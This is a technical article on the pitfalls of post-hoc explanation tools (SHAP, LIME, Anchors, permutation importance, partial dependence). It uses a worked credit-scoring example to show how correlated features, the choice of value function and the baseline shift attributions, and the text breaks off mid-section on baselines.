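# Pitfalls of explainable machine learning: attribution bias, extrapolation in LIME and unstable anchor rules

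## What explanation tools compute and how they can go wrong

Explainable machine learning is a branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for a trained model's outputs. A trained model is a function that takes a row of input values, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns a prediction. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past cases. Each input variable is called a feature. A lender's features might include income and loan amount, while a text classifier's features are often the presence of particular words. People can read the weights of a model that is a short weighted sum, but they can't read one made of several hundred decision trees. Researchers have therefore built tools that give post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's behaviour produced afterwards by a separate program. Most of these tools feed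 the model altered inputs and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internals. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the roots of the field back some 200 years, to the first regression models, but date its rapid growth to around 2015.

A tool can explain a single prediction or the whole model. A declined applicant wants to know why they were declined, while a risk officer deciding whether to put the model into service wants to know how it behaves in general. The answers can differ because a feature that matters a great deal on average may play no part in a particular case, and vice versa. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, linked this distinction to trust in a prediction and trust in a model, and proposed building trust in the model by explaining a few well-chosen predictions.

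### A credit model with two features

Take a bank that wants to predict how many days late a borrower will run over the life of a loan. Its model has two features, loan amount (x1) and monthly repayment (x2). Both are standardised, so the average applicant has the value 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Large loans usually come with large repayments, and the two features have a correlation of 0.95. Training has produced this formula:

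predicted days late = 20 + 10·x1

The bank declines anyone with a prediction above 30. The formula leaves out monthly repayment, which can easily happen when two features carry nearly the same information and training favours short formulas.

With real data nobody has the correct explanation to hand, and Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl give this as a reason why explanations are harder to grade than predictions. In an invented example one can fix the truth in advance. Here it is

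actual days late = 20 + 10·x2 + chance

where the chance part has variance 100. What makes these borrowers late is the monthly burden, and the bank's model uses its near-twin. The mistake costs little accuracy: the model's average squared error is 110, and the best possible model would have 100. The applicant in the calculations below has x1 = 2 and x2 = 2, so the model predicts 40 days and the bank declines the loan.

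### What each tool returns

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when the values of one feature are shuffled, for example by randomly reassigning loan amounts among applicants. One scores the model on a dataset before and after shuffling the column, repeats the shuffling several times and averages the drop in performance. In the example, shuffling loan amount raises the squared error from 110 to 300, an importance of 190. Shuffling monthly repayment doesn't change the error, so its importance is 0. According to *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the number measures how important a feature is to a particular model, not the feature's intrinsic predictive value. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) use the term "model reliance" in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* to keep that distinction clear.

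Partial dependence is the average prediction as one feature varies over its range. Computing it at a loan amount of 2 means setting every applicant's loan amount to 2, leaving their other features unchanged, and averaging the model's predictions. For loan amount, the result is a straight line that rises ten days per unit, while for monthly repayment it is flat at 20 days. The procedure pairs large loans with tiny repayments whether or not such loans exist, and scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* warns that with correlated features it creates "absurd data points".

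The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP, a family of tools that treats the features as players and the prediction as the payout. One reveals the features one at a time, notes how far the prediction moves at each step, and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Write v(S) for the prediction when only the features in the set S are known, s for the number of features in S and n for the number of features in total. The credit of feature i is then

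φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

with the sum running over every set S that does not contain i. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ ( v({1}) − v(∅) ) + ½ ( v({1,2}) − v({2}) )

If an unknown feature takes its average value, 0, the tool compares the prediction against a baseline of the average applicant. For the declined applicant, v(∅) = 20, v({1}) = 40, v({2}) = 20 and v({1,2}) = 40. Loan amount gets ½·20 + ½·20 = 20 days and monthly repayment gets 0.

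The order of revealing matters when features interact. Suppose the bank adds 6 days whenever both features exceed 1. Then v({1,2}) is 46 and the other three values don't change. Loan amount adds 20 days if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 23. Monthly repayment gets the average of 0 and 6, which is 3. The two credits sum to 26, the gap between this applicant's prediction and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and proved that Shapley values are the only additive credits that have it together with two other natural properties. Their result is for a given v, but v depends on how one fills in the hidden features. Drawing them without regard to the known ones (interventional) can lead to different credits than drawing them given the known ones (conditional).

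LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 paper, explains a single prediction. It makes many altered copies of the input, called perturbations, and runs the model on them. It then fits a weighted sum, called the surrogate, to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME returns a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues require such a list to be locally faithful, meaning that it corresponds to how the model behaves near the input. For the declined applicant, if both features stay plain numbers, LIME returns a weight close to 10 for loan amount and close to 0 for monthly repayment. LIME's 10 is consistent with SHAP's 20 because LIME gives the change per unit, while SHAP gives the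 total effect of being two units above average.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the list of weights with an if-then rule. An anchor is a rule that is true of the input and almost always keeps the prediction the same for perturbations that satisfy it. Its precision is the share of those perturbations that keep the original prediction, and the paper required at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all perturbations to which the rule applies. A good anchor for the declined applicant is "if loan amount is above 1, decline". It has a precision of 100% and, if loan amounts follow a bell curve, a coverage of about 16%. The paper gives some similar rules for a model of 400 boosted decision trees that predicted which Lending Club loans would turn out bad. A FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough for "bad loan", and a score between 649 and 699 together with a loan between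 $5,400 and $10,000 was enough for "good loan".

### Model, data and cause

All of these results identify loan amount, rather than monthly repayment, as the feature that matters. That is correct for the bank's formula but nearly the opposite of what is true of borrowers. "Which feature matters?" can be a question about the model, the data or causes in the world, and in this example each question has a different answer.

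| Question | Loan amount | Monthly repayment |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model compute? (change in predicted days late per unit) | 10 | 0 |
| What is true of the data? (correlation with actual days late) | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| What would happen if someone changed this feature and kept the other fixed? (change in actual days late per unit) | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the bank tells the declined applicant that loan amount accounts for all 20 of the days above average. This is true of the model, but the applicant takes it as advice and asks for a smaller loan, 0.8 instead of 2, over a shorter term that keeps the monthly repayment the same. The prediction drops to 28 days and the bank approves the loan, although the expected delay is still 40 days. Another applicant with the same figures keeps the loan amount and extends the term until the monthly repayment is average. The bank still declines this applicant,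 even though the expected delay has halved to 20 days.

In practice, too, answers about the model can differ from answers about the data. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a boosted-tree model on twenty random features to predict a target unrelated to any of them. The training sample was small, and the model fitted the noise. SHAP assigned importance to the features because the model used them. Permutation importance, computed on new test data, rated them all irrelevant because none helped to predict the target. Both tools worked correctly, and it takes both results to see that the model relied on features with no predictive value.

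A correct account of the model can also be good evidence that something is wrong with the data. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The association was real in that dataset, but it came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion, so Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that neither the classifier nor its accuracy figure should be trusted.

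Causes are even harder to identify, because a model trained to predict uses any feature associated with the outcome, whether or not it is a cause. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl give the example of wet ground, which helps to predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, though hosing down the street will not bring rain. Molnar, König and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which they knew every causal link. They fitted a linear model with five features, which explained 94% of the variation in the outcome. All five weights had a magnitude of about one third. Three of the features did not cause the outcome, but the weights did not distinguish them from the two that did.

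Attributions are causal in one sense. A tool that overwrites an entry and reruns the model is intervening on the model's input, and can find out how that entry affects the output. But the intervention doesn't change the borrower. In the world, changing one thing tends to change others. For example, a smaller loan over the same term also means a smaller repayment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these tools, distinguish attribution from causal effect. They note that an attribution can be read as a causal effect only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which hold even more rarely. Verma, Lahiri and colleagues (2021), in *Pitfalls of Explainable ML*, encountered the same gap in industry, where most explanations don't show a clinician which feature to change to improve a patient's outcome.

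Molnar, König and colleagues allow a causal reading of partial dependence only when the model performs well and the remaining features are the right ones to adjust for. The credit example suggests that the model must perform very well. With monthly repayment held fixed, the true effect of loan amount is zero, but the partial dependence plot shows an effect of ten days per unit, even though the model's error is only 10% above the minimum. When two features are this closely related, accuracy on ordinary applicants barely distinguishes the right formula from the wrong one.

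### A general list of pitfalls

Unjustified causal interpretation is the last pitfall listed in *General Pitfalls*. The list mainly concerns tools that describe a whole model, though many of its entries also apply to explanations of single predictions. The first entry is the belief that one tool suits every purpose, which the twenty-noise-features experiment illustrates. Two entries are about the model more than the tool. If a model predicts badly on new data, even a perfect explanation of it is a poor guide to the world. A complicated model is also often unnecessary, so Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with a linear model or a decision tree and moving to a more complex model only if the gain in accuracy is worthwhile.

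Many of the listed pitfalls involve dependence between features. When features are dependent, tools that alter one at a time produce unrealistic inputs. Variants that avoid this problem measure something else, so their results have to be interpreted differently. Correlation measures only linear relations, so a value near zero does not prove that two features are independent. The recommendation is to add at least one measure that detects nonlinear relations.

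Interactions between features can also make a partial dependence plot misleading. In one simulation, the outcome contains the term −6·X2, plus +12·X2 whenever a third feature is zero or above. The effect of X2 is therefore −6 for half the cases and +6 for the other half. These effects average to zero, so the partial dependence plot for X2 is nearly flat, and a reader would conclude that one of the strongest features in the data has no effect. Drawing a separate curve for each case shows both groups.

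A random forest trained on 100 cases can show an effect for a feature that has none, and the effect changes shape with each new sample. Testing 50 useless features at the usual 5% level gives a 92% chance that at least one looks significant. A plot or bar chart looks the same whether or not its assumptions hold, and Molnar and colleagues remark that the tools do not indicate when something is wrong.

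### Four terms for what can go wrong

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. It is easily confused with plausibility, which Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) define in *Explanation Bias is a Product* as alignment with the reasons humans give. An explanation that gave the monthly repayment as the reason would seem sensible to most loan officers but would be false of the bank's model. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the run, the input or the model changes in a way that should not matter. Extrapolation means querying a model on inputs unlike any in its training data, where training did not constrain its output.

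The fourth term, attribution bias, has no single agreed meaning. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, use it for a bias in crediting quotations. They tested 11 language models and found that the models named the right author more often when the author was white, and especially a white man. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term for a tendency to cite documents labeled as human-written over those labeled as machine-written. Both meanings concern giving credit to people or sources, not explaining a prediction.

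*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a distortion that arises when a tool blanks out features. The model's predictions shift towards one class, for instance "healthy", even while the evidence for the correct class is still visible. Kamp and colleagues define a method's attribution bias by how far its choice of most important words lies from the choices of other methods. On that definition, the only method to get the answer right would count as the most biased. As a check, they trained text classifiers on random strings of punctuation with random labels, so that there was nothing to learn and no position in the string deserved more credit than another. Some methods still distributed credit very unevenly. One gave more to the start of the string, and another gave more to full stops than to commas. The method that differed most from the rest was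 also the furthest from an even spread.

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides a prediction or a model's accuracy among the features. Attribution bias here means systematic error in that list, so that the wrong features get credit for the question asked, however often the tool is run. The same attribution can be biased for one question and not for another. The attribution of 20 days to loan amount and 0 to monthly repayment is unbiased as a description of the bank's formula but severely biased as an explanation of why borrowers pay late.

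An explanation can be stable but wrong. In scikit-learn's example of a random forest trained on breast cancer data, many of the measurements are near-copies of each other. When one is shuffled, the forest still gets the information from the others, so permutation importance makes every measurement look unimportant. Repeating the shuffles gives the same misleading result.

An explanation can also be faithful but unstable. Suppose the bank retrains on next year's applicants and the procedure happens to keep monthly repayment instead, giving 20 + 10·x2. The declined applicant still gets a prediction of 40 days, and across all applicants the old and new predictions typically differ by about three days. The Shapley values describe each model exactly, yet they change from 20 and 0 to 0 and 20.

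Attribution bias can also occur without extrapolation. If a tool fills in a hidden loan amount only with values that fit the known repayment, every query is realistic, yet the tool still gives monthly repayment credit for a formula that does not contain it. Extrapolation can also be harmless. The partial dependence plot sets the loan amount to 2 for an applicant with an average repayment. Real applicants with a loan that large have repayments around 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the invented applicant's repayment is about six standard deviations from theirs. The plot is still correct for the bank's model, because the formula is the same straight line everywhere. But a model made of decision trees could fit the real applicants just as well and give almost any prediction for the invented one.

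## Credit shared between correlated features

Computing a Shapley value requires a number v(S) for every set S of known features, but a model returns a prediction only when every feature has a value, so SHAP has to fill in the hidden features. For example, if the declined applicant's monthly repayment is known but the loan amount is hidden, SHAP can draw loan amounts from all applicants or only from applicants with a similar repayment. Because the two features have a correlation of 0.95, these two groups have very different loan amounts, and monthly repayment gets either none of the credit or almost half, depending on which group is used.

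### Two value functions for one model

Let x_S be the values of the known features and X_R the hidden features, which vary from one case to the next. With E for the average, the two value functions are

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional function averages over hidden values from the whole population, while the conditional function averages only over cases that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two are equal only when the features are independent.

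The difference is easiest to see in the bank's formula without its constants, f(x1, x2) = x1. Both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the applicant is now at (1, 1). Three of the four values are the same either way: v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 1. The fourth, v({2}), is the average loan amount when the tool knows only the monthly repayment. The interventional function ignores the repayment and returns 0. For the conditional function, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use the standard formula for normally distributed features,

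E[X_R | x_S] = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where μ holds the means and Σ the covariances. With two standardised features it shrinks to the correlation times the known value, so v({2}) = 0.95. The Shapley values follow.

Interventional:
φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Conditional:
φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.95) = 0.525
φ₂ = ½(0.95 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.475

Monthly repayment does not appear in the formula, yet it gets 47.5% of the credit. When repayment comes first in the order, it predicts the loan amount almost completely, so the loan amount adds only 0.05. This result has no sampling error, so more data would not change it. Of the declined applicant's 20 days above average, the interventional version attributes all 20 to the loan amount, while the conditional version attributes 10.5 to the loan amount and 9.5 to repayment.

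For any correlation ρ, the conditional credits are x1 − ρ·x2/2 for loan amount and ρ·x2/2 for monthly repayment. At a correlation of 0.2, the applicant at (1, 1) gets 0.9 and 0.1. The credit for loan amount also depends on the repayment. At a correlation of 0.95, an applicant with the same loan but a repayment of 1.4, which is not unusual for a loan of that size, has the same prediction but gets 0.335 and 0.665. Monthly repayment then gets about twice the credit of loan amount, even though the model doesn't use it. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) traces this effect to the conditional averages. When features are independent, a linear model's credit for a feature depends only on that feature's distance from its mean, but when they are correlated, it also depends on the values of the other features.

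When the model uses both features, correlation brings their credits closer together. Chen and colleagues simulated the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the point (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the credits are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, their conditional credits become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. Both equal 2.5 when ρ = 1.

A chart labelled "SHAP" can show either version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function but approximated it by assuming independent features, which in effect computes the interventional one. KernelSHAP, their tool for any type of model, works this way. TreeSHAP, a faster tool for models made of decision trees, has an interventional route and another that uses the number of training cases in each branch. Recent releases default to the interventional route, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).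 *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), however, describes the conditional version as the standard. The branch-count route resembles the conditional version but would still give monthly repayment no credit. This is because trees hold no information about a feature they never split on, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

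### True to the model or true to the data

The case for the interventional version rests on the premise that an explanation should describe the function inside the computer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an applicant's true loan amount from the number entered into the model. Among borrowers, loan amount and repayment may influence each other in complicated ways. Inside the computer, the entered numbers simply cause the output, and changing one does not change the others. To learn what one input does, we can therefore fix its value and draw the other inputs from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the fixed value. This gives the interventional value function.

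A second premise is that a feature the function ignores must get zero credit, a property that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call Dummy in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The conditional version violates this premise, even though a theorem guarantees that Shapley values satisfy Dummy. Janzing and colleagues explain that the two are consistent because the theorem applies to v rather than f. Monthly repayment is a dummy in f, but not in the conditional game, where revealing it moves v from 0 to 0.95. The theorem therefore holds for both versions and gives no reason to prefer one.

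Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but the conditional version gave credit to the other seven as well. They had estimated the conditional averages directly from matching rows in the data, which works badly when values are rarely repeated. If each of a patient's values is unique in the dataset, the first feature revealed identifies the patient and gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same credit, whatever the model. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Counting near-matches as matches helps, but the credits then depend on how close a match has to be.

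One of their objections is weaker than it looks, because it depends on changing the list of features, a problem discussed again below. They show that the conditional credits for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the credits for each model. This would be a problem for a forest, which combines the outputs of many trees. In their example, a feature gets 22.5 from one model, nothing from the other and 13.25 from the two combined. But each model on its own was explained with only the feature it uses. If both features are included throughout, the credits are 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25.

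Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and concluded that the interventional version was more accurate. They defined the correct credit as a feature's weight times the feature's distance from its mean. For a linear model, this is the interventional Shapley value, so the comparison favored the interventional version by definition. The experiments show how much the two versions can differ, but not which one is better to use.

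Chen and colleagues argue that people don't always want an explanation of the function itself. A biologist who models drug response usually cares little about the particular model, since many others would predict equally well. Chen's team took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model whose training sets many weights to zero and tends to keep one feature from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. The Dummy property is harmful here because a gene that matters gets no credit if the Lasso happened to keep a closely correlated gene instead, just as the bank's model kept loan amount.

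Their loan experiment gave the opposite result. They trained a model on LendingClub data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by credit and set the top ones to the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. For a linear model, this follows almost directly from the definition, but a declined applicant needs to know which changes would lower the predicted risk. In the running example, conditional credit gives monthly repayment 9.5 of the 20 days, so the applicant might reasonably start there, although changing it alone would not change the prediction.

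The two sides disagree most sharply over features that a model is not allowed to use. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, recall the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles although gender was not an input. Interventional SHAP would give gender zero credit by construction, but conditional SHAP might not. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, conditional SHAP still gave it credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They see this as a way to find hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, though they add that a plain correlation analysis can do the same job. Sundararajan and Najmi consider such credit a false alarm, because an auditor may conclude that the model is sensitive to a feature it ignores.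 It is a false alarm if the rule is that the formula must not contain gender, but a real finding if the rule is that predictions must not vary with gender.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The conditional version requires a model of how all the features depend on each other, which the bank never needed for its predictions. The interventional version queries the bank's model on combinations that never occur, such as a large loan with a tiny repayment. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. That is a fair warning against using one version by default, but it doesn't rule out using either version for a question that fits it. They also allow for narrow uses with a clear interpretation.

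In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant the clearest. It draws each hidden feature separately, so even the hidden features are no longer correlated with each other. This variant also produces the most unrealistic inputs, so clarity is a poor reason to choose it.

Some researchers bring in causal knowledge instead. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies asymmetric Shapley values to gene data. These values use the conditional function but allow only orders that put causes before their effects. If the loan amount determines the repayment, loan amount comes first and gets all 20 days. If borrowers start from a repayment they can afford and the loan amount follows from it, repayment comes first and gets 19 days. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior assumptions a serious limitation.

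| Question about the declined applicant | Version | Loan amount | Monthly repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which entries produce this prediction? | Interventional | 20 | 0 |
| Which features carry information about this prediction? | Conditional | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| The same, if loan amount determines repayment | Asymmetric | 20 | 0 |
| The same, if repayment determines loan amount | Asymmetric | 1 | 19 |

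Chen and colleagues' view that the choice depends on the use is the most defensible. The interventional version suits debugging a model and telling an applicant what would change a decision. The conditional version suits screening for candidate genes and looking for proxies of a prohibited feature. It also depends less on which of two strongly correlated features the model happens to use after training. If the bank retrains its model and gets 20 + 10·x2, the interventional credits swap completely, while the conditional ones change only from 10.5 and 9.5 to 9.5 and 10.5.

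Even so, the top feature changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable when equally good models can rank similar features in opposite orders, because no ranking can then reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and include every feature all at once. The conditional version also does not identify causes. In the example, only repayment makes borrowers late, but the conditional version attributes about half the effect to loan amount under either formula.

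### The Bank of England staff experiment

In a June 2026 post, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England's Model Review and Development Division used a simulation to examine how much correlation matters in practice. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated features. Most correlations in the second dataset were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, and a few were stronger, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

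On each dataset they fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network, and explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They used Spearman's rank correlation for the top ten features to compare each feature ranking with the ranking of the weights that generated the data. This correlation is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

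With independent features, the scores were close to 1. With correlated features, the median scores typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative scores. For two rankings of the same ten features, a score of 0.8 means that features are typically about two places out of position, and a score of 0.3 means more than three. A random order gives about four. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the list or out of the top ten, and features with little or no true weight moved up.

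Cickovic and Serafino conclude that explanation methods are reliable only when features are independent. Their design does not fully support this, because the score compares the explanation with the process that generated the data, not with the trained model. A low score can mean that the tool misdescribed the model, or that it correctly described a model that had weighted the features differently from the true process. The bank's two-feature model is an extreme case. The true ranking puts monthly repayment first, but the model's formula uses only loan amount, and interventional SHAP correctly gives loan amount all the credit. That explanation scores −1, the lowest possible score, even though it describes the model accurately.

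Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examine separately whether the model fits the data and whether the tool explains the model. The linear regression is the natural control because it has the same form as the process that generated the data and should recover the true weights almost perfectly from 50,000 rows. Even if the other 49 features explained 90% of a feature's variance, the standard error of its weight would be only about 1.4% of the noise's standard deviation.

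The tools should also work well on a linear model. Interventional SHAP and the slope of the partial dependence line are both proportional to a feature's weight, permutation importance is proportional to the weight squared, and LIME returns the weight itself if it leaves the features as plain numbers. If all the features have the same spread, each tool reproduces the ranking of the weights, whether or not the features are correlated. Scores near 1 for linear regression on the correlated data would therefore suggest that the other models' scores fell largely because of how those models distributed their weight. Low scores would suggest a problem with the tools' settings, unequal spreads, or true weights too close together to rank reliably.

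The chart in the post has a separate box for each model, but the text gives one range for the correlated data and no figure for linear regression alone. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the reported range comes from the models' errors and how much from the tools'. Running the four tools directly on the generating formula, instead of on a trained model, would isolate the tools' errors.

The experiment is still good evidence about a common use of these tools, which is to draw conclusions about the data. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. For that purpose, it doesn't matter which step fails. In their simulations, SHAP and LIME often disagreed with the true effects even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. These results seem to conflict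 with the near-perfect scores at the Bank because Ragodos and colleagues scored explanations of individual predictions, where SHAP multiplies a feature's effect by its difference from the mean. Under f = x1, a borrower with a loan one unit below average gets a credit of −1, although the effect of loan amount is positive, and a borrower with an average loan gets 0. Dividing the credit by the difference from the mean removes this part of the mismatch.

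The choice of model alone can change the ranking on real data. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models to recognise past heart attacks among 1,500 people in the UK Biobank, using ten features, most of them correlated. The models had similar accuracy, but SHAP ranked some features very differently across them. Body mass index came last in two models, seventh in another and third in the fourth. For one person, LIME counted alcohol consumption as evidence for a past heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. With no known correct attributions to compare against, these results can't show that either tool was wrong, and the models may have used the features differently.

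### Detecting shared credit

The easiest check, which needs no explanation tool, is to draw a heatmap of the correlations between all pairs of features, as Salih and colleagues do. The strong pairs matter more than the median, because the median can be 0.20 even when some features are near-copies of each other. Pairwise correlations can also miss dependence on several features at once. If one feature is the sum of ten independent features with equal spread, its correlation with each is only 0.32, but together they determine it completely. Predicting each feature from all the others catches such cases.

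The next check is to compute both versions for the same prediction and compare them. For the declined applicant, the interventional credits are 20 and 0 and the conditional ones are 10.5 and 9.5, so the way the tool fills in hidden features determines which feature gets credit for 9.5 of the 20 days. A feature with no interventional credit but a lot of conditional credit is probably correlated with something the model uses. The comparison is only as good as the estimate of the conditional averages, and Sundararajan and Najmi's results show how unreliable a crude estimate can be.

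A third check is to duplicate a feature and see how the credit changes. The simplest version adds the duplicate column to the data, leaves the model unchanged so that it ignores the new column, and runs the explanation again. If monthly repayment is duplicated, the interventional credits at (1, 1) are still 1 for loan amount and 0 for repayment, and the duplicate also gets 0. The conditional credits change from 0.525 for loan amount and 0.475 for repayment to 0.367 for loan amount and 0.317 for each copy of repayment. The two repayment columns now receive 63% of the credit, although the model uses neither and its predictions haven't changed.

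Kumar and colleagues derived the general rule for how duplicating feature B changes the credit given to feature A. Without the copy, A's credit is ½Δ(A, ∅) + ½Δ(A, B), where Δ(A, S) is what A adds once the features in S are known. With the copy, it is ⅓Δ(A, ∅) + ⅔Δ(A, B), because A comes before both copies in only a third of the orders. They point out that this affects fairness audits. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking feature that always matches it, an audit that lists both gives different numbers from an audit that lists only one, even though the model behaves identically on all real cases.

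The interventional version passes this test but can fail another, in which the model is retrained with the extra column. If the bank duplicates the loan amount column, any two weights that add up to 10 give the same predictions for real applicants. Training might produce weights of 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 15 and −5. The declined applicant's interventional credits would then be 20 and 0, 10 and 10, or 30 and −10. Each pair of credits correctly describes its own formula, so the training procedure determines the split, whereas in the conditional version the tool determines it.

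Salih and colleagues instead remove features. To calculate their normalised movement rate, they remove the top feature, retrain the model, record how far the other features move in the ranking, and repeat. A lower rate means a more stable ranking. On airline passenger satisfaction data, the rate was 0.231 for a boosted-tree model and 0.445 for a single decision tree. A high rate is a sign that correlated features are swapping positions, but a low rate doesn't prove that the ranking is correct.

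### Repairs and what they cost

Conditional SHAP takes a lot of computation. The tool needs an average for every set of known features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Ten features give 1,024 sets, and the 50 in the Bank of England experiment give about 10¹⁵. In practice, tools use a sample of the sets, but for each sampled set they must still estimate how the hidden features depend on the known ones. Chen and colleagues found a shortcut for linear models, in which one long calculation can be reused for every later explanation. With 1,000 sampled sets, that calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

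A much faster way to spread credit in the gene experiment was to replace the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model whose training tends to share weight among correlated features, and explain it with ordinary interventional SHAP. This recovered the true genes about as well as conditional SHAP had, and fitting the model took seconds. It works when the aim is to learn about the data and one is free to choose the model, but it doesn't help a bank that has to explain a model already in use.

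Newer software has made the estimation easier, though not exact. The R package shapr offers several methods, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses general-purpose networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables. As of September 2026, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* found that neither shapr nor a similar package provided confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importance across a whole dataset. Users of those packages therefore could not easily tell whether a difference in importance between two features was real or due to estimation error.

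Causal SHAP needs a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. Cickovic and Serafino observe that most practical projects don't have one, and they consider both conditional and causal SHAP too demanding and too fragile for routine use with many features. The 20-and-0 and 1-and-19 splits above show how much the credit could shift if the graph is wrong.

They recommend reporting credit for groups of features instead, such as credit behaviour or demographics, with the tool revealing or hiding a whole group at a time. If the groups are independent of each other, the interventional and conditional versions give exactly the same credit, provided that the tool samples the features in a hidden group together. For example, if the bank's model also used the applicant's age, and age were unrelated to the loan, loan amount and monthly repayment would form one group with a credit of 20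 days under either version. Groups usually remain somewhat correlated, so the two versions still differ, but much less than they do for nearly identical features.

Correlated features have to be grouped before their credit is calculated. In the duplicate test, the conditional credits of the two repayment columns add up to 0.633. Treating the columns as one feature from the start gives 0.475, the same as before the duplication, so grouping also solves the problem that Kumar and colleagues found.

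The same reasoning applies to importance for a whole dataset. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes what a feature contributes to prediction on its own from what it adds once all the others are available. In the bank's data, loan amount alone explains 90.25 units of the variance in days late and monthly repayment alone explains 100. When the other feature is already available, loan amount adds 0 units and monthly repayment adds 9.75. Someone who looked only at these added amounts might drop both features as nearly useless and lose the 100 units they explain as a group.

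Grouping features also reduces computation. Fifty features in eight groups leave 256 sets to evaluate. But Cickovic and Serafino warn that with many correlated features, even defining sensible groups can become a research task. Grouping also hides which features within a group the model uses, which the declined applicant still needs to know. The bank can report interventional credits within the group and note that the split might differ for another equally accurate model.

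## Credit that depends on the baseline or the type of feature

Grouping correlated features gives them a combined credit, but that total still depends on the baseline, because additive attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. The declined applicant's total is 20 days when the baseline is the average applicant, but only 10 days when it is an applicant with a loan amount of 1, the largest loan the bank approves.

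The baseline can change how credit is split among the features as well as the total credit. For example, the model f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 predicts 1 for the input (1, 1). With a single baseline, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the input's values and the others have the baseline's values.

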